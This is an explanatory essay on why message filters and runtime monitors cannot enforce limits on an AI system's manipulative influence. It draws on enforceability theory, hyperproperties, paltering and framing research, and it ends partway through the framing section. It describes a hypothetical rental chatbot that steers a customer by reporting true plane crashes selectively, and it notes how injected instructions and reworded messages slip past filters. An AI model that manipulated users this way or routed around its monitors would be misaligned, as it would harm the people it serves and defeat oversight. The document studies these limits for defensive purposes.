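# Manipulation and undue influence through messages that content rules allow

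## What a message filter checks, and what counts as manipulation

A message filter checks the output of an AI system, alone or with the conversation so far, and allows, blocks or replaces it according to fixed rules or a trained classifier. Companies put filters on chatbots to stop insults, leaks of personal data or instructions for weapons. Filtering suits such material because the danger is in the text itself. Manipulation and undue influence, however, harm the listener state, which is the beliefs, preferences, mood and trust of the person who reads the message. (Undue influence goes beyond what the relationship between speaker and listener justifies; the term also names a doctrine of contract and gift law.) A permitted message, one that breaks none of the filter's rules, can do this harm as well as a forbidden one.

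Suppose a customer with a plane ticket to a wedding 900 kilometres away asks a car-rental site's chat assistant whether she can hire a car when she lands. The assistant thanks her for asking, then mentions that two passenger planes have crashed in the past month, that investigators have not yet found the cause of either crash, and that a comfortable car is free in her home town on Friday. In this hypothetical case, everything the assistant says is true and polite, and no rule on the site forbids talk of air accidents. The customer gives up her seat and drives, although driving that distance is far more dangerous than flying it. The example is adapted from *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which points out that a speaker can keep someone off a plane just by telling them about real, recent crashes.

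### Three kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a word or topic rule, which compares a message with a list of patterns and blocks it if any match. A rental firm might list the phrase "guaranteed lowest price" and the names of its competitors. The rule checks only the characters in the message, so it allows the reply about the plane crashes, which contains no listed pattern. If the firm added "crash" to the list, the rule would also block replies that used the word to tell customers what to do after an accident in one of the firm's own cars.

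A trained content classifier takes the same text, often with the earlier turns of the conversation, and returns a score or label for each category its developers care about, such as harassment or self-harm. It learns from labelled examples, so it catches paraphrases that a word list misses. Some newer versions use a language model to judge the text against a written policy. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested one of these, DynaGuard, as a baseline. In one test case, a shopper wants to return a camera, and the agent under DynaGuard's supervision gets the order of steps wrong by looking up and disclosing her purchase without first checking who she is.

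A shield is a filter that controls the order of actions by enforcing a formally written rule over sequences of them, using a simplified model of the environment. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a shield called ContrAgent, for agents that act by calling tools (software functions such as "issue refund" or "send email"). Before a proposed call runs, ContrAgent applies a fixed set of yes-or-no tests: which tool the agent is calling, whether an argument matches a pattern, whether the caller holds a permission, and whether a count or an amount is under its limit. The answers go into a finite automaton, a simple machine that changes state with each event to track as much of the history as the rule needs. ContrAgent outputs "block" if the call would permanently break the rule and "pass" otherwise.

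Their worked example is a refund policy under which an approval must come first and no refund may exceed $42. With U for "until" and G for "at every step", one way to write it is

(¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42).

Suppose the approval has come and the agent proposes a $50 refund. The proposal meets the first half of the rule but not the second, so it is blocked before any money moves.

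On SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, ContrAgent raised the rate of correct blocking on forbidden tasks from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks barely changed (91% before, 90% after). Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and the implementation grew out of that company's software, so an outside replication would be welcome. The failures they report are more relevant to manipulation, and they have no motive to exaggerate them. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and search results, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent, and others took effect through the text of its reply. ContrAgent does test the model's text, but only by matching patterns, as the word rule does.

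Other shields take in more. The one that Kamath and colleagues built can look up the state of the firm's records, for instance whether an order belongs to the customer asking about it. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, add a language model that turns free-text task descriptions and tool outputs into labelled events to which the rule can apply. None of these systems has an input for what the customer believes. An engineer could write a rule with the condition "the customer knows that driving is riskier than flying", and the formula would be perfectly good logic. But something would have to supply the yes or no at each step, and no tool call returns it. (Why a cleverer rule about messages does not get round this takes a proof of its own.)

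### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion, nudging

Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour by communication. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, which the listener can inspect. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the listener's decision-making. The paper acknowledges that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame the client's body in the same session.

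Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief. A speaker can deceive without saying anything false, as the plane crashes show, though on most definitions the speaker must think the belief is false. People can also manipulate without deceiving, since playing on someone's emotions may influence them without changing what they believe. Coercion changes a person's options, not their reasoning. Carroll and colleagues adopt a definition from the philosopher Allen Wood, on which the coercer leaves the target only one acceptable choice and the target, thinking clearly, takes it.

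Nudging means arranging choices in a way that predictably changes what people pick, without removing any option or changing the financial incentives. A cafeteria nudges its customers when it puts fruit at eye level. A surgeon also nudges her patients when she gives an operation's survival rate as 90% rather than its fatality rate as 10%, because some evidence suggests that patients then choose surgery more often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) reports the usual defence against the charge that she is manipulating them, which is that she has to present the figure one way or the other. It also gives the reply that people on a packed subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a job candidate to bump his rival out of the door.

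These definitions depend on facts that are hard to establish about a machine. Carroll and colleagues sort the definitions along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so raises the reward it receives in training. One analysis uses causal diagrams, in which this incentive requires a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the person's state. For example, a recommender that collects reward over many visits gains by making the user easier to please next week. The incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A system may never discover the behaviour that would raise its reward, and one with random settings could, with tiny probability, manipulate someone by chance. The same analysis says a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects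 some objective, a definition that makes no claim about a machine's inner life. One published test of intent asks whether the system had alternatives and whether its action was at least as good as any of them, judged by the system's own goals and its own model of the world. Nobody can readily extract those goals or that world model from a language model.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Asking her is not enough to establish this, because people misjudge how such systems work and the question itself makes them more likely to say yes. Harm, on one definition, means that she is on balance worse off than she would have been without the action, so measuring it requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Her earlier self is a poor baseline, since people change without any manipulation, often for the better. The text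 of the message therefore settles none of the four questions, because the answers depend on the training set-up, the system's planning, what the person notices and how she would have fared otherwise.

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish outcome harm from process harm. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from what a person comes to believe or do. Process harm lies in the way the influence works, when it bypasses or overrides the person's judgement. In their scheme, manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion never does, but either can lead to outcome harm. Sound arguments for a better diet, for example, may trigger an eating disorder. Company content policies mostly target outcome harm, for example by blocking text that encourages self-harm, and El-Sayed and colleagues think this works well in clear-cut cases. In other cases, the outcome depends on who receives the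 message. The same advice to count calories can help one user reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight.

Their remedy is to concentrate on process harm, which they regard as less contested and easier to act on. A filter cannot always detect process harm from the text alone, even though process seems more visible there than outcome. They say in a footnote that arguments in technical language the listener cannot follow are not rational persuasion, but veer into manipulation that only looks like it. The same paragraph of sound statistics can therefore be rational persuasion for one reader and manipulation for another.

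*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Google DeepMind, makes intent part of the definition again: manipulation *deliberately* circumvents a person's capacity to reason. In practice, the researchers count manipulative cues, which are features of the text, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency, that a reader or classifier can mark. Counting cues is a reasonable stand-in for process harm, but in nine studies with 10,101 participants, the frequency of cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

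### Rival accounts in philosophy

Philosophers have not agreed on what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins with ten tactics one person might use on another and looks for what they have in common. The tactics include guilt trips, nagging, charm, exaggeration and making the other person doubt their own judgement.

One proposal is that manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this definition fits hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine them, but it excludes all ten of Irving's cases because Tonya still deliberates every time. A looser reading that covers any non-rational influence would count dressing up for a job interview as manipulation. An influential revision defines manipulation by its secrecy. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation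 as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets the target into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion out of proportion, or attention fixed on what matters least. Iago does all of this to Othello. Supporters disagree over whether to judge what is faulty by the manipulator's own standard or an objective one. The pressure account starts from cases like that of a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug, which makes refusing unpleasant but still possible. Most of its supporters claim only that such pressure is sufficient for manipulation, and accept that there are other kinds.

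Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is careless influence, meaning that the manipulator chooses a method without regard for whether it shows the target any reason to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk explains that he now calls this "indifference" because "careless" made readers picture lazy people, when the typical manipulator schemes carefully.

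These accounts give different answers about a case that Klenk takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her things like "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should. She cancels. Mike's influence isn't hidden, so on the hidden-influence view he has not manipulated her, and Klenk takes that as a reason to reject the view. On the pressure account, he clearly has. On the trickery account, the answer depends on the standard used to judge her guilt. If it is objectively excessive, Mike has tricked her into it, but by his own standard the guilt is fitting and he has not. On the carelessness account, the answer depends on whether Mike cared if her guilt pointed to a real reason to stay home, or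 cared only that it would work.

Carroll and colleagues lean towards treating covertness as part of manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about the influence is persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Janice fits neither description well. She did not welcome the guilt, but she could still take the trip, which coercion would have ruled out under the definition they borrow from Wood.

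The rental assistant is close to the reverse case. It puts no pressure on the customer, but the purpose of the crash reports is hidden from her, and she ends up more afraid than the risk warrants. This is manipulation under the hidden-influence and trickery accounts, but not under the pressure account. A company that simply bans "manipulation" hasn't said which of the two cases it means to stop.

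When software produces the message, it is also unclear whose attitude counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries many versions of a page and keeps those that hold users longest. It could settle on a version that anyone would call manipulative if a person had designed it, though no person intended the effect. One could drop the requirement of intent, deny that the algorithm manipulates, or use "manipulation" in a looser sense. One could also follow Klenk and ask whether the page was selected with any regard for users' reasons. This last option seems the most useful for AI systems, because engineers can investigate how a system came to produce a message without first deciding whether a machine has intentions.

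### What a check on the text could apply

| Account | What a text check could mark | What else one must know |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | A missing disclosure, such as who profits from the advice | Whether this listener is aware of the influence, or could easily become so |
| Trickery | False or exaggerated claims, given a trusted source to compare them with | What the listener already believed and felt; on some versions, what the speaker thought true |
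| Pressure | Threats, repeated requests, appeals to guilt | How heavily the cost weighs on this listener, and how free she is to refuse |
| Carelessness | Very little | How the speaker, or the training process, arrived at the message |

The pressure account is the easiest for a filter to apply. A classifier could learn to flag Mike's sentence, but it would probably also flag the same words from a sister passing on a plain fact that Janice would want to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives harder cases. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body provoke fear, often without giving new information, yet few people would call them manipulative. And if Tonya is about to do something seriously wrong, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulation.

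Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, defining manipulation matters less than identifying what people object to in an influence and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. A list of manipulative cues does roughly this, and it is a sensible place for an engineer to start. A filter using such a list would block some guilt trips, but it would find nothing to flag in the rental assistant's reply, which contains a thank-you, two accurate reports of accidents and a true statement that a car is free on Friday.

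## Why a rule about messages cannot state a limit on influence

An engineer whose filter passed the rental assistant's reply would probably try to write a better rule. She could match more phrases, track more of the conversation, or combine several classifiers. Schneider's computer security paper *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) addresses how far such improvements can go. Schneider had firewalls and operating systems in mind, but the argument covers any component that watches a system step by step and can stop it, including a message filter.

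### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider calls such a component an execution monitor. It runs alongside a program, receives each step that the program is about to take, and terminates the program if the step would break the policy. An execution is a finite or infinite sequence of steps. The monitor has the steps so far and nothing else, so it has no information about what the program will do later or how else the program might have run. (A compiler that analyses the whole program in advance has some of this information, and the result doesn't apply to it.)

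A policy, in Schneider's broad sense, is any yes-or-no test P on a set of executions Π, usually everything that a program can do. A monitor can only apply some test p to one execution at a time. Write σ for any execution, τ for a finite one, τσ for τ followed by σ, and σ[..i] for the first i steps of σ. A monitor can enforce P only if three conditions hold:

1. P(Π) ⇔ ∀σ ∈ Π: p(σ). A set of executions complies exactly when each member complies on its own.
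2. ¬p(τ) ⇒ ∀σ: ¬p(τσ). If a finite execution fails the test, every continuation of it fails too. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a bad beginning pass in the hope that a later step will repair it.
3. ¬p(σ) ⇒ ∃i: ¬p(σ[..i]). Every execution that fails has already failed after some finite number of steps, because the monitor has to reject it at some point.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, meaning that any violation can be identified from a finite part of a single execution.

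Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule is an automaton with two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. In that state, it accepts every step except Send and terminates a program that attempts one. The rule meets all three conditions. Whether a run complies depends only on that run, nothing that happens after a forbidden Send can make the run acceptable, and the violation is complete as soon as the Send occurs. The engineer's main task is to define Send so that it includes every way the program can send a message, and there may be many.

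*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the result to AI agents that call tools. A gate that must decide before each irreversible action can enforce exactly the safety properties its automaton can represent, given a fixed list of true-or-false facts from outside. The theorem assumes those facts are correct. In Ray's example of an email assistant, a counter is enough to enforce a spending cap, but deciding whether an email contains personal data requires a judge that can make mistakes.

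Some policies fail Schneider's conditions altogether. Suppose a program holds a secret bit x and prints a public bit y, and on one run both are 1. The secret has leaked if the program always prints a copy of x, but not if it prints the result of a coin toss. The run is identical in both cases, so it can't show on its own whether the secret leaked. That depends partly on the values y takes in other possible runs.

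The policy "no information flow" breaks condition 1. The set of all four combinations of x and y complies, because y reveals nothing about x. If the two runs in which x and y differ are removed, y always equals x, so the remaining set violates the policy even though both of its runs were in the set that complied. A test that judges each run separately cannot accept the first set and reject the second. Schneider concludes that no monitor enforces exactly this policy.

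### A limit on influence in symbols

A limit on influence resembles the information-flow policy. Let ℓ be a listener as she is when a conversation begins. Let c be the transcript of the conversation, and let B(ℓ, c) be a number between 0 and 1 that describes her afterwards, such as the probability she assigns to a claim or the probability that she will make a certain choice. Let r be a reference conversation, the one against which to measure. The limit is

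|B(ℓ, c) − B(ℓ, r)| ≤ ε, for every listener ℓ.

A limit on the size of the change doesn't by itself separate manipulation from rational persuasion, since a good argument can also cause a large change. The separation depends on the choice of reference conversation, r. If r is silence, the limit counts every effect of the conversation, including what the listener learned from sound evidence. If r is a talk with an honest adviser who gives her the relevant facts, the effect of those facts is present in both conversations and cancels out. The remaining difference is closer to undue influence, and the limit ε can be as large as the relationship between speaker and listener justifies.

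Researchers have proposed limits of this kind for social media. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020) argues that two feeds should count as similar if they lead the user to similar decisions. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) proposes a statistical test for whether a filtered feed influences the user's decisions too strongly, compared with a reference feed. In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) use as their reference what the user would see without filtering, such as a chronological timeline. Their audit is practical because it compares the informational content of the two feeds and so needs no private information about users, but it uses similar content as a stand-in for similar effects on a person.

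A message filter cannot enforce the limit for two separate reasons. It has the transcript but cannot observe the listener's state, and the limit requires a comparison with a conversation that did not take place.

### Two listeners with one transcript

The observation obstacle has a short proof. Suppose two listeners, Ann and Beth, have conversations with the same transcript c. Ann ends within ε of where the reference conversation would have left her, and Beth doesn't. A filter is a function f that takes a transcript and returns "allow" or "block", so f(c) is the same for both women. If f(c) is "allow", the filter is wrong about Beth, and if it is "block", it is wrong about Ann. So every such filter is wrong about one of them. Combining filters doesn't help, because the combination is still a function of the transcript.

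In the rental case, let B be the probability that a customer gives up her flight and drives, and let the reference conversation be the same reply without the reports of plane crashes. Suppose that B is 0.50 for every customer after the reference conversation, and that the firm sets ε at 0.10. The crash reports raise B to 0.52 for a customer who knows how the risks of flying and driving compare, and to 0.80 for one who doesn't. The same permitted message therefore shifts B by 0.02 for one customer and 0.30 for the other.

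Suppose also that 95 of every 100 customers are informed. The message is useful to them because airlines have rescheduled flights for extra inspections since the crashes, and it prompts them to check their departure times. The other five are uninformed, and the message pushes them towards the more dangerous journey. A filter must either allow the message, which harms those five, or block it, which deprives the other 95 of something they could use.

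A filter that decides by coin toss still has to trade one kind of error for the other. If it blocks the message with probability q, it misses a fraction 1 − q of the harmful cases and wrongly blocks a fraction q of the harmless ones, so the two error rates add up to 1. To miss only 10% of the harmful cases, it must block the message for 90% of the informed customers, or about 86 of the 95. Ray proves more generally that for any tolerated rate of misses, there is a minimum rate of false blocks, and no rule, ensemble or wrapper that uses the same information can go below it.

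More information sometimes lowers that minimum. Suppose that four of the five uninformed customers, but only ten of the 95 informed ones, ask the assistant earlier in the chat whether flying is safe. A filter that blocks the crash reports for everyone who asked would miss one harmful case in five and wrongly block about 11% of the harmless ones. With the same rate of misses, the coin would wrongly block 80%. Giving a filter the whole conversation is therefore worthwhile. But the uninformed customer who didn't ask has the same transcript as 85 informed ones, so the filter lets the crash reports through to her too.

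The proof requires only that two possible listeners with different beliefs could share a transcript, even though two actual listeners rarely will in a long conversation. This is possible because the words someone types don't settle what she believes. People keep doubts to themselves, ask questions on behalf of a relative, or read without replying. The problem shrinks as the listener reveals more about herself, so it is worst for a first message to a stranger.

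### The conversation that did not happen

Even if the monitor could read the customer's mind and had the figure 0.80, it couldn't tell whether the assistant had broken the limit. That depends on where the reference conversation, which she never had, would have left her. If it would have left her at 0.50, the influence is 0.30, but if it would have left her at 0.75, the influence is only 0.05.

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) define terms for rules of this type. They call an execution a trace. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of *sets* of traces, and a system satisfies it if its full set of traces is one of those sets. Hyperproperties can therefore express rules about how executions relate to each other, such as information-flow policies.

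We can write the influence limit in this way by treating the assistant and the listener as one system with a set of traces T. Each trace records what the two write and what the listener believes at each point. The limit is that, for all traces t and t′ in T, if both begin with the same listener in the same state and t′ contains the reference conversation, then the listener's final beliefs in t and t′ differ by at most ε. A violation consists of two finished conversations, neither of which is a violation on its own.

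Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of rule 2-safety, because two finite traces are enough to refute it. They show that one can verify it as an ordinary safety property of a larger system made of two copies of the original running side by side. They imagine an observer who collects such evidence by resetting the system whenever she likes and starting a new execution. Software allows this, but a customer who has read about the plane crashes can't go back to not having read about them. Researchers therefore compare groups of different people, as Akbulut and colleagues did when they reported belief change relative to participants assigned to a non-AI baseline. These comparisons estimate a causal effect across a group, but the limit applies to each person.

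A firm might therefore prefer to limit the average. In the rental example the average shift is (95 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.30) / 100 = 0.034, which is under 0.10, so a message that moves five people by 0.30 each would satisfy an average limit. An average limit is also harder to monitor than an individual one. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a similar case, a promise that a service's mean response time over all executions will stay under one second. No finite record of slow responses can show that the promise was broken, since enough fast ones could still bring the mean down. Blocking messages can even push an average over the limit, whereas removing executions never violates a safety property. If the filter withheld the crash reports from only the 95 informed customers, the average shift among the remaining recipients would rise from 0.034 to 0.30.

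A monitor could also construct the missing conversation. Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, point out that some rules refer to executions the system will never produce. One of their examples compares a program's history, in which operations overlap in time, with an idealised history in which the same operations run one after another. They give the monitor a generator, a function that takes the observed trace and produces traces to compare it with. If these include every trace that could match, and none does, the monitor can safely report a violation.

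For influence, the generator would be a model of the listener that predicts what she would have believed after the reference conversation. Suppose it predicts a belief between 0.45 and 0.55. With a bound of 0.10, a final belief of 0.80 is certainly a violation and 0.52 is certainly within the limit, but 0.60 could be either. These verdicts depend on the range being right. In Chalupa and colleagues' examples, the definition of the program or data structure determines which traces belong in the range. People have no such definition, so the range would have to come from experiments on other people.

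### Recording the listener's state

Suppose the rental site showed each customer a slider after every message and asked how likely she was to drive. If she answered honestly and the question didn't influence her, this would remove the observation obstacle. The informed customer's transcript would show 0.52 and the uninformed customer's would show 0.80, so their transcripts would no longer be identical.

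The firm could then write a simpler rule, that no reading may differ from the customer's first reading by more than 0.10. This is a safety property, since a single reading outside the range violates the rule whatever the later readings are. But because the rule measures change from her starting point, it can penalize the assistant for changes it didn't cause and miss influence that keeps a reading from changing. If a customer moves from 0.50 to 0.65 because of the evening news, that counts as a violation even if the assistant had no effect on her. Another customer would have dropped to 0.30 if an honest adviser had told her the risks. If the assistant keeps her at 0.50 by changing the subject, it still complies with the rule.

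The monitor would also be too late. Schneider noticed that some safety properties are impossible to enforce, such as a guarantee that no user will wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, because a monitor can't stop time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) generalizes this by distinguishing controllable actions, which a monitor can prevent, from observable ones, such as the tick of a clock, which it can only watch. In the paper's examples, a monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by refusing the login, but it can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request" because it can only observe the deadline passing.

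A change of belief is like the clock tick, because the filter controls whether a message goes out but not how it affects the customer. The filter therefore cannot enforce "Her reading never moves by more than 0.10", even with the slider in place. It can enforce "after a reading has moved by more than 0.10, the assistant sends nothing more on the subject". Such a rule would help somewhat where influence builds up slowly. If no single message moved anyone by more than 0.04, the filter could stop messages once the shift reached 0.06 and stay within the bound. But the rule cannot prevent a single message from moving a customer by 0.30.

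### Stricter rules and what they block

Schneider's paper contains the best reply to this argument. A monitor that can't enforce the wanted policy P may still be able to enforce a stricter policy P′ that implies P. Schneider notes that mechanisms described as preventing information flow do this. One example is the rule against sending after reading a file, which can be used without solving the problem of information flow. It stops a program from mailing out a secret document, but it also blocks harmless messages, such as "running late, start without me" sent after the program has opened a printer manual.

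The same approach works for influence in principle, and one can write down the most permissive rule that would do the job. It allows a transcript c only if

|B(ℓ, c) − B(ℓ, r)| ≤ ε for every listener ℓ who might be reading.

Any rule that allows more than this will sometimes let a violation through, while a stricter rule is safe but blocks more than it has to. In the rental example, the rule blocks the crash reports for all 100 customers because of five of them, and it would do so even if there were only one. The more varied the audience, the less the rule allows. A site open to the general public has some readers who are frightened, grieving or unusually trusting, and nearly any interesting sentence could move one of them by 0.10.

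To use the rule, the engineer would also have to know how every possible reader responds to every transcript. This is easy for files, because a program that sends no messages can't leak anything by message. The corresponding claim about people might be that no customer shifts by more than 0.10 if the assistant never mentions accidents. That psychological claim could be false, because a warm remark about how relaxing the drive is might move someone just as far.

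In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker call a monitor sound if everything it lets out complies with the policy, and transparent if it leaves compliant behaviour unchanged. A stricter rule keeps soundness but gives up transparency. Schneider's limit case is a policy that permits no executions. The nearest equivalent for a chat assistant is sending no messages, which prevents every forbidden phrase but gives the customer no help.

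Saying nothing may violate a limit on influence. Suppose the reference is an honest adviser, who would have told the uninformed customer how the risks compare and left her at 0.20. An assistant that says nothing leaves her at 0.50, which is 0.30 from the reference and three times the bound. Ligatti and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a policy by halting only if doing nothing complies with the policy. The filter therefore has no safe fallback when an honest reference makes silence a violation. A firm can avoid this by choosing silence as its reference, but then every useful fact the assistant supplies counts as influence.

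Ray's experiments give some idea of how much a cautious filter blocks in practice. Twenty-three language models, acting as judges, scored 132 short instructions, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. Ray then set each judge's blocking threshold to keep the rate of missed attacks below a chosen target. With a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the attacks and blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. With a target of 5%, the procedure set every judge to block everything.

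The 5% result probably reflects the small sample more than the judges' performance. Each threshold was based on about half of the 35 attacks, and with so few examples the usual statistical correction is already larger than 5%, so even a perfect judge would have done no better. The 78% is more informative, though it also comes from a small, artificial test. These judges also had an easier task than judging influence, because an instruction to steal data is harmful no matter who reads it.

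Stricter rules may still be a good idea. A firm could ban accident reports from sales chats and accept that some customers will miss useful news. It could also tolerate a stated risk, such as by allowing any message that pushes fewer than one reader in a hundred past the limit on influence. But to apply that rule, the firm would first have to measure how messages affect readers, and those measurements would have to detect the five uninformed customers in every hundred.

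### Rewriting instead of blocking

Schneider's monitor can only halt the program. Ligatti and colleagues study a stronger monitor, the edit automaton, which can also suppress a step or insert one of its own. It can hold back a series of doubtful steps, let the program continue as if they had gone through, and release them once the series turns out to be acceptable. Databases similarly save either all the changes in a transaction or none of them.

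This lets an edit automaton enforce some policies that aren't safety properties, such as the rule that a program which does anything must eventually run an audit. A monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce this rule, because an execution without an audit breaks it but a later audit would repair the violation, contrary to condition 2. The edit automaton holds back the program's actions until the audit comes. Ligatti and colleagues call the wider class infinite renewal properties. An infinite execution satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do.

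In the rental chat, the corresponding rule would require figures comparing the risks of flying and driving after every accident report. The filter could hold the crash reports until the assistant had written the figures, or add the figures itself. Suppose the longer message leaves an informed customer at 0.51 and an uninformed one at 0.57. Both are within the bound, and the 95 customers still hear about the crashes. This is better than allowing or blocking the original message, and rewriting is usually the better tool for known problems like this one.

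The two-listener proof still applies to the rewritten message. A customer who distrusts statistics or can't follow them might read the figures and stay at 0.80, and her transcript would be the same as everyone else's. Ligatti and colleagues state that a monitor has access only to individual executions, so an edit automaton can't enforce a rule about how executions relate to each other. Ray adds that substitution doesn't enlarge the class of policies a gate can enforce on irreversible actions, although safe substitutes can reduce the burden of enforcing them.

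Editing or blocking a message also changes what the system does next. Ray describes two systems whose judges have the same error rates and which behave identically without a filter. When the filter blocks the first step, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Similarly, if a filter removes a chat model's crash reports, the model could describe long airport queues instead, which would affect the customer in the same way without using a forbidden word. An engineer can't discover this from old transcripts, so she has to test the assistant with the filter running.

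Holding messages back also works only while nobody outside needs to see them. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't hold back an email until it has checked what the program does with the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. A filter that judged a message by how it changed this particular customer's mind would have the same problem, because she can't react to a message she hasn't read.

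## Misleading with true statements: selection and framing

A firm could also have its filter check each factual claim against a reliable source and block the false ones. The rental assistant's reply about the plane crashes would still pass, because everything in it is true. Listeners draw conclusions that go beyond a speaker's words, so a speaker who can predict those conclusions can lead someone to a false one without stating it.

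### What a true sentence implies

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people take more from a remark than its literal meaning. He argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating by giving as much information as the conversation needs, saying only what he has grounds to believe, keeping to the point and being clear. When a remark seems not to meet these expectations, they look for an interpretation that does. Grice's example is a teacher whose reference for a philosophy student mentions only his good English and regular attendance. The reader assumes that the teacher would have praised the student's philosophy if he could, and concludes that the student is bad at it. Grice called such an unstated conclusion an implicature.

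The rental customer asked about hiring a car at her destination, so she assumes that the plane crashes the assistant mentioned are relevant to her plans and infers that flying has become risky enough to reconsider. The assistant never stated this, since it could have added "but flying is still much safer than driving" without contradicting itself. A fact-checker who works claim by claim would therefore miss the false claim, which exists only in the customer's inference.

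### Paltering

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studies people who deliberately exploit such inferences. It defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. Paltering differs from an outright lie because the statements are true, and from a lie by omission because the speaker does more than leave a mistake uncorrected. The paper opens with the example of President Clinton, who told an interviewer in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The present tense made the sentence true because the relationship had ended months earlier.

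In the main experiment, each of 80 students played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development, which the buyer intended. The researchers prompted each seller to ask about the buyer's plans. Some buyers told the truth, some claimed they would build housing, and others paltered with true but misleading lines such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." The seller then wrote down the lowest price he or she would accept, knowing that a higher sale price meant a larger cash bonus.

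Sellers who heard the truth would accept $53.6 million on average, against $46.5 million after a palter (a true but misleading statement) and $45.2 million after a lie. Of those who heard the palter, 8% believed that the buyer planned commercial development, compared with 3% after the lie and 92% after the truth. Neither the prices nor the beliefs differed significantly between the palter and the lie. Sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until the researchers revealed the buyer's plans, and then they rated the palterers nearly as dishonest as the liars.

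The sample is small. The buyers also knew which answer they were giving, so their manner may have contributed to the gap between 92% and 8%, though it is unlikely to explain it. One of the five authors, Francesca Gino, has faced allegations of data fabrication in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' page *Living #49*, where her collaborators report who handled the data, three of the other four authors state that she helped collect data only for this paper's survey of executives; the fourth did not know.

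Another of their experiments suggests how speakers respond to a rule against lying. Participants imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start, and a buyer asked by email whether it had ever had problems. When the choice was between the truth and the lie "This car has never had problems", 55% chose the lie. When the choice was between the truth and a palter about how smoothly the car drove and how well it had started in the cold, 71% chose the palter, although the researchers had set its chance of a sale at 60%, compared with 80% for the lie. People seem to treat the truth of each sentence as a partial excuse for misleading someone. A company that trains or instructs a model only to avoid false statements may therefore leave it free to palter.

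The text contains evidence of these palters because the seller doesn't answer the buyer's question. A classifier could learn to flag evasive replies to direct questions, but it would have less evidence in the rental chat, where the customer never asked whether flying was safe.

### Framing

A speaker can also influence a choice by describing the same facts differently. In the classic experiment reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the students given this version, 72% chose the first programme. The other version described the same outcomes as deaths. Under the first programme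 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of the students given this version chose the first programme.

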